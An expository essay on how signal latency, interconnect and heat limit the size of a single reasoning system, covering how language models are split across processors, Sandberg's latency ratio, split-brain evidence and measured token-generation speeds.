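# Latency, Interconnect and Heat as Limits on the Size of a Single Reasoning System

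## How one AI system is spread over many processors

A large AI system runs on many processors, which pass results to one another through wires and optical fibres. Each message takes time to arrive, the wiring takes up space, and every processor gives off heat that a cooling system must remove. Some writers infer from these facts that a unified artificial mind cannot grow without limit, because past some size its parts would spend most of their time waiting for one another. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) worked through the physics for computers as large as planets. Versions of the argument recur in debates about how powerful AI could become.

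The argument concerns a single reasoning system, meaning one whose parts must exchange results before it can take its next step of thought. One language model split across eight chips is such a system, but a thousand chatbots answering different people from the same building are not, however much hardware they share.

### What a language model computes

A language model uses a long series of arithmetic operations to predict what comes next in a text. It reads and writes text in tokens, which in English average about four characters, or three quarters of a word. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model processes a token. The model first turns the token into a list of several hundred to about 16,000 numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, from around a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in large ones. In each layer, an operation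 called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

A model's parameters are the numbers it multiplies by at each layer, and training sets them. To write a reply, the trained model makes a forward pass, adds the resulting token to the text, and repeats. Each pass ordinarily needs the token from the previous one, so a thousand-token reply takes a thousand forward passes, one after another.

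In training the text already exists, so the model can guess the next token at every position of many texts at once. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The training program uses them to adjust all the parameters, which completes one training step. Avesani and colleagues put a typical step at one to ten million tokens. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, used 3.2 million per step, or about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Delay affects training and running a model quite differently, because training proceeds in large steps that each contain a lot of independent work, while running a model proceeds in very small steps that depend on one another.

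### Why one chip is not enough

The first limit on a single chip is memory. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, and the chips that do this work (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) hold tens or at best hundreds of gigabytes. Training needs more memory, often four to ten times the size of the model, because the chip must also store gradients, intermediate results and the records that guide each adjustment. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the limit for a chip with 96 gigabytes. A standard training method uses ten bytes per parameter, so the chip can train a model of at most about 9 billion parameters, and that leaves no room for intermediate results.

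Training on a single GPU would also take too long. Avesani and colleagues estimate that one GPU could process about 10,000 tokens per second with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training text would take more than three years. Meta trained the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in about two months on around 16,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

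### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers divide a model's work among processors in four ways, each requiring the processors to exchange data at a different rate. Most of the examples below come from Avesani and colleagues, who use a toy model the size of GPT-2 (128 million parameters, 12 layers) on eight GPUs, with about 524,000 tokens per training step. A model that small would fit on one GPU, but it is enough to show how the four methods differ.

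**Data parallelism** gives every GPU a complete copy of the model and a different share of the text. Each of the eight GPUs processes about 65,000 tokens. The GPUs then combine their gradients, 256 megabytes each, in an operation called an all-reduce, in which every processor contributes a partial result and receives the total. This synchronises the GPUs once per training step, because no copy can start the next step without the total. After training, copies that serve different users don't need to communicate. Even one exchange per step slows training when the links are slow. Avesani and colleagues joined seven GPUs with 10-gigabit-per-second connections and got 4.69 times the speed of a single GPU, with nearly a quarter of each step spent on the exchange.

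**Pipeline parallelism** assigns successive layers to successive processors. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight GPUs could hold 12 each. Each GPU computes its layers and sends the result to the next, so messages pass only between neighbours, once per stage. Training adds a second message per stage in the opposite direction, during the backward pass. If the GPUs process one batch at a time, seven of the eight are idle at any moment. In training, engineers keep most of them busy by cutting the batch into small pieces and feeding these in one after another. This doesn't work for a single reply to one user, because the first GPU cannot start on the next token until the last GPU has finished the current one.

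**Tensor parallelism** splits the arithmetic inside each layer. Each of eight GPUs holds an eighth of every layer's parameters and computes part of the layer's output, and the GPUs must add up their parts before the calculation can continue. This takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. In the toy model, the forward pass needs one every 1.5 milliseconds. A full training step needs 768 of these exchanges, while data parallelism needs one. *How To Scale Your Model* notes that a data-parallel exchange can run in the background while the chips compute, whereas a tensor-parallel exchange holds up the computation that follows. It also finds that for most models the method stops being worthwhile somewhere between 8 and 16 chips.

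All this traffic makes a single task faster because it lets all eight GPUs work on the same token at the same time. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) found that, for models in use, tensor parallelism moved the most data and gave the quickest response on short texts, while pipeline parallelism moved the least data and responded more slowly.

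**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and a router picks one or a few of them for each token. Suppose eight GPUs hold different experts and the router spreads tokens evenly, one expert to a token. Seven in eight tokens then need an expert on another GPU. The GPUs send these tokens' lists of numbers to the experts and send the results back, so each layer requires two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The exchanges are as frequent as in tensor parallelism but can involve much less data. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that in the worst case, with few processors relative to active experts, expert parallelism moves as much data as the simplest form of tensor parallelism, but that careful placement of the experts often reduces the amount considerably.

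Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, argue that there are only four ways to divide a model's arithmetic among processors. Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Engineers can split a single multiplication along the batch of text (data parallelism) or along the width of the layer (tensor parallelism), or they can give different multiplications to different processors, either in sequence (pipeline parallelism) or side by side (expert parallelism). The analysis leaves out attention, where engineers also split one long text into stretches, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard this as data parallelism with some extra communication.

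Large training runs combine these methods. The run for Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs (64 × 8 × 8). Engineers usually keep each tensor-parallel group inside one server, where the links are fastest, and split work across servers with the methods that need less communication.

### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the time before the first bit of a message arrives, however small the message. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. A message of M bytes, sent a distance D over a link of bandwidth B in which signals move at speed v, takes roughly

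time = M / B + D / v

*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) uses these same four quantities to study training across several datacentres.

Suppose two processors are 1,000 km apart on a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second, and one sends the other 256 megabytes of gradients. Putting the data on the link takes 2.6 milliseconds, and the journey takes another 5. A second cable would halve the loading time but wouldn't shorten the journey. Now suppose the message is one token's list of 16,384 numbers, as when a model is writing a reply. These 32 kilobytes take a third of a microsecond to put on the link, but the journey still takes 5 milliseconds, about 15,000 times as long. Sandberg repeats an old saying among network engineers, credited to David Clark, that money cures bandwidth problems but can't change the speed of light.

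Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at roughly 204,000 km per second (*Disjoint in Name Only*, 2026), about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. This gives a delay of about 5 microseconds per kilometre. Newer fibres guide the light through a hollow core instead of solid glass. Physics World describes one from the University of Southampton that carries signals 45% faster, and *Real Time Fully Loaded C band Low Latency Long Haul Transmission* (2025) puts the saving from such fibres at more than 1.5 milliseconds per 1,000 km. The hollow core reduces the delay to about 3.4 microseconds per kilometre, which leaves little room for improvement because the delay in a vacuum would be 3.3.

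| Path | Distance assumed | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Across a chip | 1 cm | 0.3 nanoseconds |
| Across a rack (a cabinet of servers) | 2 m | 10 nanoseconds |
| Across a building | 200 m | 1 microsecond |
| Between two sites | 100 km | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Across a continent | 4,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Half way round the Earth | 20,000 km | 100 milliseconds |

The chip figure comes from Sandberg's later essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, which assumes that signals on a chip move at a tenth of the speed of light. The figures in the other rows are the distance multiplied by 5 microseconds per kilometre. Delays on real long-distance links are close to these figures. *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (2026) gives 120 to 180 milliseconds for a round trip between continents, or 60 to 90 each way.

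The table understates delays over short distances because it counts only travel time. Switches, chips and software add further delays. Epoch AI takes 9 microseconds as a reasonable latency for one exchange inside a cluster, while a signal needs only 1 microsecond to cross the building. Most of the delay inside a building therefore comes from these other sources, and better hardware could in principle reduce it. But Epoch AI finds that latency has improved less since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

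An all-reduce also sends messages in successive rounds, and each round adds the latency again. Passing results around a ring of 1,024 processors takes 2,046 rounds. Combining them in a branching tree takes about 20, but uses bandwidth less efficiently when the messages are large.

A compute region is a group of processors close enough to exchange signals quickly relative to the length of a step. In practice it may be a chip, a rack, a building or a site, depending on the step. In the toy model, tensor-parallel exchanges happen every 1.5 milliseconds. A building is easily small enough for this, but a one-way signal to a processor 100 km away would take a third of the interval.

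### The argument in five premises

The case for a limit on the size of a single reasoning system runs as follows.

1. A unified mind needs its parts to exchange results between steps of thought.
2. Signals cannot travel faster than light.
3. Heat and wiring prevent anyone from packing processors together without limit.
4. A mind that gains processors must therefore spread out, and messages take longer to cross it.
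5. Past some size this delay costs more than the added processors bring, so it caps the mind's useful size.

The speed limit (2) is settled physics. Heat (3) is partly physics and partly engineering. Sandberg notes that a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius but its surface only with the square, so a machine that sheds heat through its surface runs hotter as it grows. How much heat each processor makes, how much a coolant can remove and how densely wires can run are engineering questions whose answers change with each generation of hardware. The growth of delay (4) follows from geometry if designers add processors faster than they shrink them.

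The need for constant exchange (1) is open to dispute because "unified" is vague. Sandberg observes that in the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most of the work alone and slower high-level ones step in when needed. He conjectures that a much larger mind could add more such levels and remain unified, so few messages would have to cross the whole system. Data parallelism is a modest example of parts that work alone for long stretches and still produce one model. A defender of the premise can answer that eight copies that process data separately and combine their results only once per training step do not form a single reasoning system.

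The cap on useful size (5) is the most disputable premise, and much of the dispute is over what "useful" means. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* accepts that signals would take long to cross a very large machine compared with local processing, but denies that this makes such machines impossible. If only total computing capacity matters, a bigger computer is always better, and the speed of light limits size only where the parts must stay synchronised. How tight that limit is depends on the latency ratio, which is the time a signal takes to cross the system divided by the time one local processing step takes.

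## When delay stops a system from acting as one

Whether a delay matters depends on how much the parts of a system could have done while they waited. Sandberg put a number on this in the 1999 paper:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

The latency ratio, S, is the number of steps a part could complete while a signal crosses the whole system. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* writes it as L/t, where L is the distance across the system and t is the duration of one step, which may be a clock cycle or another basic operation.

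If every part must receive a signal from the far side before each new step and has no other work in the meantime, each round takes t + L and the part computes for a fraction 1/(1 + S) of the time. It is busy 91% of the time at S = 0.1, 50% at S = 1 and 9% at S = 10. Above S = 1, waiting takes longer than computing, but the system still works, and a designer who tolerates more idle hardware can build a larger one.

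### How far a system can extend

In a sphere of radius R, a signal moving at the speed of light, c, takes at most 2R/c to get from one point to another. If the crossing may take no longer than one step, the largest radius is

R = ct/2

If a part sends a request and waits for a reply, the signal must travel both ways, which reduces the radius to ct/4. Both formulas describe the worst case. Two random points in a sphere are on average 36R/35 apart, about half the diameter, so a typical message takes about half the worst-case time.

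Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond. If a signal must cross a system within a one-nanosecond step, the system's radius can be at most 15 cm, or 7.5 cm if a reply must also return within the step. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 km, so that system can take about 25 steps a second.

Sandberg applies the same reasoning to a mind that runs at human speed. A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 km in 100 milliseconds, so such a mind could be about 30,000 km across, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delay began to slow it. Signals in glass fibre are slower, but they can still get halfway round the world in 100 milliseconds, so the parts of this mind could be in any city on Earth.

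These figures assume one exchange per step. If a step needs k exchanges, each of which must finish before the next begins, the radius falls to ct/(2k). With 100 exchanges, it falls from 15,000 km to 150 km. A large language model split by tensor parallelism makes two exchanges per layer in each forward pass, so k can exceed 200.

### Which step to measure against

A system's ratio can vary by many orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as a step. The table uses the one-way delays given earlier as the crossing times for the chip, the building and the web, with 100 milliseconds for halfway round the world. The company is an invented example with offices on two continents, where a message often waits overnight to be read.

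| System | Crossing time | Step | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.3 nanoseconds | Clock cycle, 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Building | 1 microsecond | Clock cycle, 1 nanosecond | 1,000 |
| Building | 1 microsecond | Time between tensor-parallel exchanges in the toy model, 1.5 milliseconds | 0.0007 |
| Human brain | 25 milliseconds | One nerve impulse, 1 millisecond | 25 |
| Human brain | 25 milliseconds | Gap between impulses at 100 a second, 10 milliseconds | 2.5 |
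| Human brain | 25 milliseconds | A reaction of the whole person, 300 milliseconds | 0.08 |
| Company | 12 hours | An hour's work | 12 |
| Company | 12 hours | A quarterly plan, 90 days | 0.006 |
| Web | 100 milliseconds | Clock cycle, 1 nanosecond | 100 million |
| Web | 100 milliseconds | A person reading a page, 30 seconds | 0.003 |

Sandberg's figures vary for the same reason. The 1999 paper puts the brain at about 1, a microprocessor at 0.001 to 0.01 and the Internet at about 3. The later essay gives 0.1 to 10 for the brain and 0.3 for a chip. The ratio also depends on the assumed signal speed. A 1 cm chip with a nanosecond step has a ratio of 0.03 if signals cross it at the speed of light and 0.3 if they move at a tenth of that. The Internet figure is based on a length of 1,000 km, which light crosses in about 3 milliseconds, so it implies a step of roughly a millisecond. If the step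 were instead the nanosecond clock cycle of the computers on the network, the ratio would be over 3 million.

How much delay limits the size of a single reasoning system depends on how often its parts need one another's results, which is often far less than once per clock cycle. A nanosecond clock would limit a mind to a radius of 15 cm only if every cycle on one side depended on the previous cycle on the other, and hardly any computer works like that. Ordinary processors already wait hundreds of cycles for data from main memory, and designers get around much of the delay by giving them other work. The maximum size therefore depends on both the hardware and how the work is divided, which physics alone doesn't determine.

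### A brain with slow fibres

The brain is a useful test because its links are slow. The 1999 estimate assumes that its signals travel at 100 metres per second. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, measured nerve fibres from three human brains under an electron microscope. Inner diameters ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres. Most of the average diameters were below 1 micrometre, but a small number of fibres were much thicker.

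A fibre's thickness largely determines how fast it carries signals. A standard formula, which Skoven, Andersson and colleagues (2025) use in *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, gives about 8 metres per second for each micrometre of inner diameter, assuming typical insulation. A fibre 0.6 micrometres across then carries signals at about 5 metres per second and takes 25 milliseconds to cover 12 cm. The thickest fibre in the sample would take under 2 milliseconds, and none would reach 100 metres per second.

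Larger brains make up for some of the extra distance. Liewald and colleagues point out that the same electrical rhythms occur in every mammal examined, although brain volumes differ several thousandfold. Larger brains have more long-range connections and some thicker fibres, which take up room. White matter, the brain's wiring, fills 6% of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40% in humans. But most fibres stay thin, and *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009) estimates that the delay between the hemispheres doubles from macaques to humans and that the range of delays grows about threefold.

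In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994) proposed that this delay is why the hemispheres specialise. They calculated that an average fibre between the left and right temporal lobes takes over 25 milliseconds to deliver a signal one way. One crossing might be tolerable, but a calculation that needs several passes back and forth would be very slow. A brain could avoid the delay by keeping everything needed for a fast, detailed task in one hemisphere. Tasks that share circuits would then cluster on the same side. The hypothesis predicts strong specialisation in animals with large brains, such as elephants and whales.

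The evidence since then has been mixed, and the computer model behind the idea turned out to be weak. In the model, two small networks represented the hemispheres and learned to match strings of binary digits. The links between them had a delay of either 1 or 10 time steps. After training, Ringo and colleagues cut the links. When the networks had to answer quickly, the cut did less damage to the pairs with the long delay, which suggested that the two networks in those pairs had learned to work more independently.

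In *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling*, Cipollini and Cottrell (2013) shifted one of the result curves by nine steps, the difference between the two delays, and found that the curves coincided. The longer delay had only made the halves start interacting later. They also found that the halves shared output units, which gave them a fast route around the slow links. Consistent with these results, their review of the anatomy found that brain areas joined by thin, slow fibres often show strongly matched activity.

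*Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction about large brains across 28 species, using preference for one forelimb as a sign of specialisation. If delay drives specialisation, species with larger brains should have fewer animals without a preferred side. Neither brain mass nor neuron number predicted the share of such animals. Larger-brained species had more animals that favour the right limb but fewer that favour the left, and only two of the six predictions held. Limb preference is a crude measure and the sample contained too many primates, so the study doesn't rule the hypothesis out. But the hypothesis doesn't predict a shift from left to right, because delay gives a reason to keep a task on one side but no reason to prefer either side.

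Some findings are more favourable to Ringo and colleagues. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* reviews evidence that the proportion of fibres joining the hemispheres falls as brains get larger, and that across 45 primates this relative loss was associated with asymmetry. This fits the idea that weak contact encourages specialisation, but it doesn't separate the effect of delay from the effect of having fewer connections. Delay probably plays some part, though a smaller one than Ringo and colleagues supposed. Even if they were entirely right, delay would only explain a division of labour within the brain of an animal that still acts as one.

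Animals can also act before corrections arrive. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) simulated how mammals of different sizes recover from a trip or a push. In the simulations, the delay from sensing to muscle force is 31 milliseconds for a 1 kg animal and grows with body mass to the power 0.21, so it would be about 185 milliseconds for a five-tonne elephant. A controller that kept correcting itself from delayed sensory signals had to react gently to stay stable, and at every body size its fastest responses took longer than the time available. A pre-planned command was about four times faster in the smallest animals and twice as fast in the largest. The brain can therefore send a complete instruction and leave the limb to carry it out, which greatly reduces the number of messages that have to arrive on time.

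### What counts as a single system

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million fibres that joins the hemispheres. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe the classic result in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. Experimenters show such a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, receives only "dog", so the patient reports "dog" and never "hot dog". The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, draws a fire.

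They tested for what they call functional unity by checking whether information given to one hemisphere could guide a response from the other. Three of the patients had a completely cut corpus callosum, and the surgeon of a fourth had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. The tasks included counting fingers at the edge of vision and naming objects by touch. The patients with complete cuts performed at chance on tasks that required the hemispheres to share information. The fourth patient showed no such failures, although the standard map of the corpus callosum implied that his remaining fibres could carry only visual information.

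*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander et al., 2025) examined brain activity in the same group of patients. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that the fourth patient's brain looked fully synchronised, with signs that signals from the front had been taking unusual routes towards the back. He is one person, and his brain had about six years to reorganise. Still, his case suggests that a few links can keep a system working as one, even if signals must take a longer route.

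Complete cuts are harder to classify. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, report that patients usually can't compare shapes or objects between the left and right halves of their vision, but can say where a flash of light appeared anywhere in view and respond to it with either hand. Perception is largely divided, while control of action seems mostly unified. In one experiment, researchers flashed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right number. This could be two agents cooperating over a very slow link, or one agent who knew the answer and had trouble saying it.

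de Haan and colleagues ask whether all the experiences in a brain belong to one subject, a stricter condition than functional unity. They conclude that the evidence can't decide the matter, and that the answer may not be a plain yes or no. *Visual integration across fixation* describes two experiments in which a split-brain patient failed to combine visual information automatically but could still do so deliberately. If that result is general, the fast processes come apart before the slow ones do.

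Computers are easier to judge, because an engineer can trace which results depend on which. A large chip often has several regions with separate clocks. When data passes from one region to another, the receiving circuit holds it for a few cycles until it is safe to read. Although the clocks are never synchronized, each region waits for the data it needs, and the program still produces one result. Such a chip is a single system under the definition used here, which requires parts to exchange results before the next step but not to keep the same time.

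Most of the web also fails this test, because its servers rarely need one another's results. A server in Oslo doesn't wait for one in Lima before sending a page, and no shared calculation would stall if either disappeared. But when a search combines results from a thousand machines, those machines form one system for a fraction of a second. Whether machines count as a single system therefore depends on the task. Defining a single system by the exchange of results makes this easy to check, but it doesn't determine whether the system has one set of aims or one point of view.

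### Fragments or layers

People often infer from long delays that a growing mind must break up into semi-independent agents. Suppose a machine takes a nanosecond per step, a neuron takes 10 milliseconds, and a thought takes the same number of steps in both. The machine then thinks ten million times faster than a person. To the machine, a one-microsecond message across a building would seem to take 10 seconds, a message to a site 100 km away 83 minutes, and one to the other side of the Earth more than 11 days. On this argument, each part would have to act mostly on what it knew locally. The parts would learn different things, and their conclusions, and perhaps their aims, would drift apart.

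Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, describes the same pressure in empires. A capital cannot hold a province if its army arrives after the rebels have had time to dig in. If local processing speeds up while communication doesn't, the centre holds its faster parts back and gives them a reason to break loose. The condition for keeping control is roughly

2L + D < T

where L is the one-way delay, D is the time the centre takes to understand the problem and decide, and T is the time a part needs to drift beyond correction.

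Slowing the whole machine down doesn't necessarily help it act as one. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a machine slowed to 3% of its original speed. Its synchronised parts can then be about 32 times wider. But the slower machine also gives off much less heat, so its total radius can grow a thousandfold, from 470 metres to 470 km. If the designer uses all of that room, the machine has about 32,000 times as many separately synchronised parts as before.

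De Haan and colleagues note that two theories of consciousness, Integrated Information Theory and Global Neuronal Workspace Theory, also imply that separate conscious agents arise when subsystems lack massive communication with one another. The split-brain evidence has not confirmed this.

Sandberg conjectures instead that a large mind could stay together by adding levels, with fast systems below and slower ones above. He supports this with the way people experience their own actions. They often feel that they consciously started actions that faster systems began several hundred milliseconds earlier, and they still feel like a single mind throughout.

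In a layered mind the size of the Earth, each level might exchange results once every ten crossing times, giving it a latency ratio of 0.1. Parts of a chip would then exchange results every 3 nanoseconds, machines in a building every 10 microseconds, sites 100 km apart every 5 milliseconds, and the whole planet once a second. Each level would keep to its own schedule, but between two planetary exchanges, each building would complete 100,000 exchanges and each chip more than 300 million. The design would work only if the parts could do that much useful work without results from the other side of the planet.

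So the layered view works only if problems divide well, with most traffic staying local and short summaries passing upwards, and if decisions from the top are still relevant when they arrive. Sandberg finds the same structure in human institutions, where slow-changing constitutions underlie faster-changing laws and policies, and warns that control fails when the layers lose touch with each other. The 2008 financial crisis may be a partial example, because regulators didn't understand how quickly financial products were changing.

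The fragmentation view holds only if the parts can change in ways that matter faster than the centre can correct them. Across the Earth, the round-trip delay 2L is about 0.2 seconds. A part that rewrote its own goals at electronic speed might drift a long way in that time. Copies of a language model with fixed parameters would not drift in this way, because their parameters stay identical until somebody retrains them, though they can reach different conclusions if they read different things.

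The evidence from brains makes the layered view the more plausible of the two for systems designed as a whole. Human brains work as one despite a latency ratio of 2.5 or more at the speed of their neurons. They have an advantage that a planet-wide machine might lack, because no part of a brain can leave and all the parts depend on the same body. Sandberg's rebellious provinces had their own resources and could survive without the capital.

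## How fast one spread-out model can think

Generating text with a language model is unusually sensitive to delay, because each forward pass needs the token from the one before. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate tokens before they answer. People don't read most of those tokens, so any time saved per token shortens the wait for the answer. Running several chains at once doesn't make any one of them faster.

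### What takes up the time

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a paper from Nvidia's research division, set out a formula for how fast a given set of chips could write. They call it LIMINAL:

time per token = max(compute, memory) + exposed synchronisation

Compute time is the number of arithmetic operations a token needs, divided by the number all the chips together can do per second. Memory time is the amount of data the chips must read for each token, divided by their combined memory bandwidth. This data consists of the model's parameters and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that attention keeps for every earlier token. A chip can fetch the next parameters while it multiplies the current ones, so the two together take only as long as the longer one.

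Exposed synchronisation is the time the chips spend waiting for one another with no other work to do, so it comes on top:

exposed synchronisation = time per synchronisation × synchronisations per layer × layers + time per hop × pipeline stages

Ordinary tensor parallelism needs two synchronisations per layer. LIMINAL assumes three, because it also divides the attention computation for a long text among the chips. Each synchronisation takes 200 nanoseconds on a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds on a larger one, and a hop from one pipeline stage to the next takes 100 nanoseconds. These values come from unusually fast specialised hardware.

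### Llama 405B on 128 chips

Meta's Llama 405B has 126 layers and needs three synchronisations per layer, or 378 per token. Suppose 128 chips share the model, each reading 4 terabytes per second from memory, and only one person is using it. The arithmetic for each token takes about 3 microseconds. Reading about 380 gigabytes of parameters and cache takes 0.74 milliseconds, and the synchronisations take 0.57 milliseconds. The total is 1.31 milliseconds, or about 760 tokens per second, close to the 776 that Davies and colleagues report. If memory and arithmetic took no time, the synchronisations alone would limit the model to about 1,760 tokens per second.

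The same model generates about 84 tokens per second on eight such chips. Sixteen times as many chips make it only nine times faster, because synchronisation's share of the time grows from under 1% to 43%.

Faster memory makes synchronisation delays matter more. Some designs with on-chip memory can read 117 terabytes per second, for which the formula gives about 2,100 tokens per second on eight chips (ignoring that their memory is far too small for this model). A group of 128 would be faster only if each synchronisation took less than about 1.2 microseconds. Davies and colleagues therefore conclude that synchronisation has to take around a microsecond, or extra memory bandwidth is wasted. With ordinary memory, the larger group is faster even at 10 microseconds, though it then generates only about 220 tokens per second.

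They also conclude that hardware can easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user, at least with models smaller than Llama 405B, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms. For Llama 405B, 10,000 tokens per second would leave 0.26 microseconds per synchronisation even if nothing else took any time. In *Serving Intelligence*, a set of undated slides with results from a later version of the formula, Sankaralingam says established technology can reach about 5,000 tokens per second, and 50,000 to 100,000 would need new algorithms and more flexible hardware. The slides also show how much the gain from extra chips varies between models. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are a small share of the total.

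| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second, 8 chips | Tokens per second, 128 chips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 80 | 780 | 9.8× |
| Qwen3 235B | 21 billion | 863 | 1,900 | 2.2× |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 billion | 1,300 | 3,800 | 2.9× |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 | 1.6× |

A model that reads few parameters per token spends little time reading memory, so adding chips can save only a little time before synchronisation between them limits its speed.

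### How well the formula matches real chips

LIMINAL is an analytical model, and its results are closer to upper limits on speed than to forecasts. When Davies and colleagues timed one multiplication from Llama 405B on an Nvidia H100 GPU, it took 736 microseconds, about five times the predicted 146. They attribute much of the gap to software, because the GPU paused to start each operation and often waited for data that a better program would have fetched early. They also found that LIMINAL's speeds were 1.6 to 2.3 times higher than those from a detailed simulator of a commercial chip, depending on the AI model.

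The later version fits better, at least on small systems. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) includes a critique of it written by a language model. According to this critique, the predictions were off by 14.3% on average for five models on a server with eight H100s, but the study then applied the formula to 128 chips and to memory that doesn't exist yet. It also assumed that an all-reduce across 128 chips takes 1 microsecond, while Nvidia's standard software takes 10. An AI-written review is weak evidence by itself, though Sankaralingam co-wrote LIMINAL and chose to publish the critique. At 10 microseconds per synchronisation, the ceiling for Llama 405B falls from 1,760 to about 265 tokens per second.

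### The same model over longer distances

A signal covers about 300 metres of fibre in 1.5 microseconds, so the speed of light begins to matter for tensor parallelism when chips are roughly the length of a large building apart. The table shows the effect of moving the chips that share each layer of Llama 405B further apart. It assumes that every synchronisation takes a single crossing, with all sites sending at once, and that nothing else takes any time.

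| Distance | One crossing | Time per token | Most tokens per second | Time for a 10,000-token chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1 microsecond | 0.38 milliseconds | 2,650 | 4 seconds |
| 10 km | 50 microseconds | 19 milliseconds | 53 | 3 minutes |
| 100 km | 0.5 milliseconds | 189 milliseconds | 5 | 32 minutes |
| 5,000 km | 25 milliseconds | 9.5 seconds | 0.1 | 26 hours |

A model spread over 100 km could still write about as fast as a person reads, but over 5,000 km, a chain of thought that takes seconds in one building would take more than a day.

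Most of this delay comes from the way the engineers divided the work. If they split the model by layers instead, one site can hold the first 63 layers and the other the last 63. The token's list of numbers crosses once in the middle of the pass, and the finished token crosses back. Over 5,000 km the two crossings take 50 milliseconds, which allows about 20 tokens per second, almost 190 times as fast as tensor parallelism over the same distance. At 100 km the crossings add only 1 millisecond to the 1.3 milliseconds the chips need, and the model could write about 430 tokens per second.

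When a model's layers are split among sites on a loop, the signal delay per token depends on the length of the loop, not on the number of sites. A loop of fibre around the equator is about 40,000 km long, and a signal takes 0.2 seconds to go round it. A model spread along that loop could generate at most 5 tokens per second.

As with any split by layers, the second site doesn't speed up a single chain. In the 5,000 km example, each site works on the chain for well under a millisecond and then waits about 50 milliseconds for its next turn. The operator can fill the gap with other people's requests. For a single chain, the only reason to accept the delay is that the model is too big to fit at either site.

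### How fast models write now

In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) measured how fast current hardware can generate tokens when speed is the only aim. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on Nvidia H200 GPUs, using software that turns the whole forward pass into one program. A token took 2.73 milliseconds on one GPU and 1.43 on eight, or about 370 and 700 tokens per second. Eight times the hardware gave less than twice the speed. All-reduces took 30% of the time on eight GPUs.

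The model has 32 layers with two all-reduces each, so each all-reduce took about 6.7 microseconds. Signal travel time accounted for less than 1% of that.

Much of the rest comes from checks between GPUs. Before the GPUs add up their partial results, each must confirm that the others have finished theirs. In the usual methods they check again afterwards, for instance to make sure that no GPU overwrites numbers another is still reading. Taneja and colleagues found that these checks take 32% to 62% of the all-reduce's time for the small messages involved in writing a single reply.

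They made three changes. Each GPU alternates between two areas of memory, so it never overwrites numbers in use and can skip the closing check. The network switch does the addition, which reduces the data each GPU receives. Each GPU also starts fetching data before confirming that the others are ready, and repeats the exchange if it started too early. These changes shortened the all-reduce by up to 52%. On eight GPUs, they made Llama 3.1 8B 18.6% faster, which would bring it to about 830 tokens per second. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B became 13.1% faster. Removing the all-reduces altogether would have made Llama 43% faster, so other costs now matter more.

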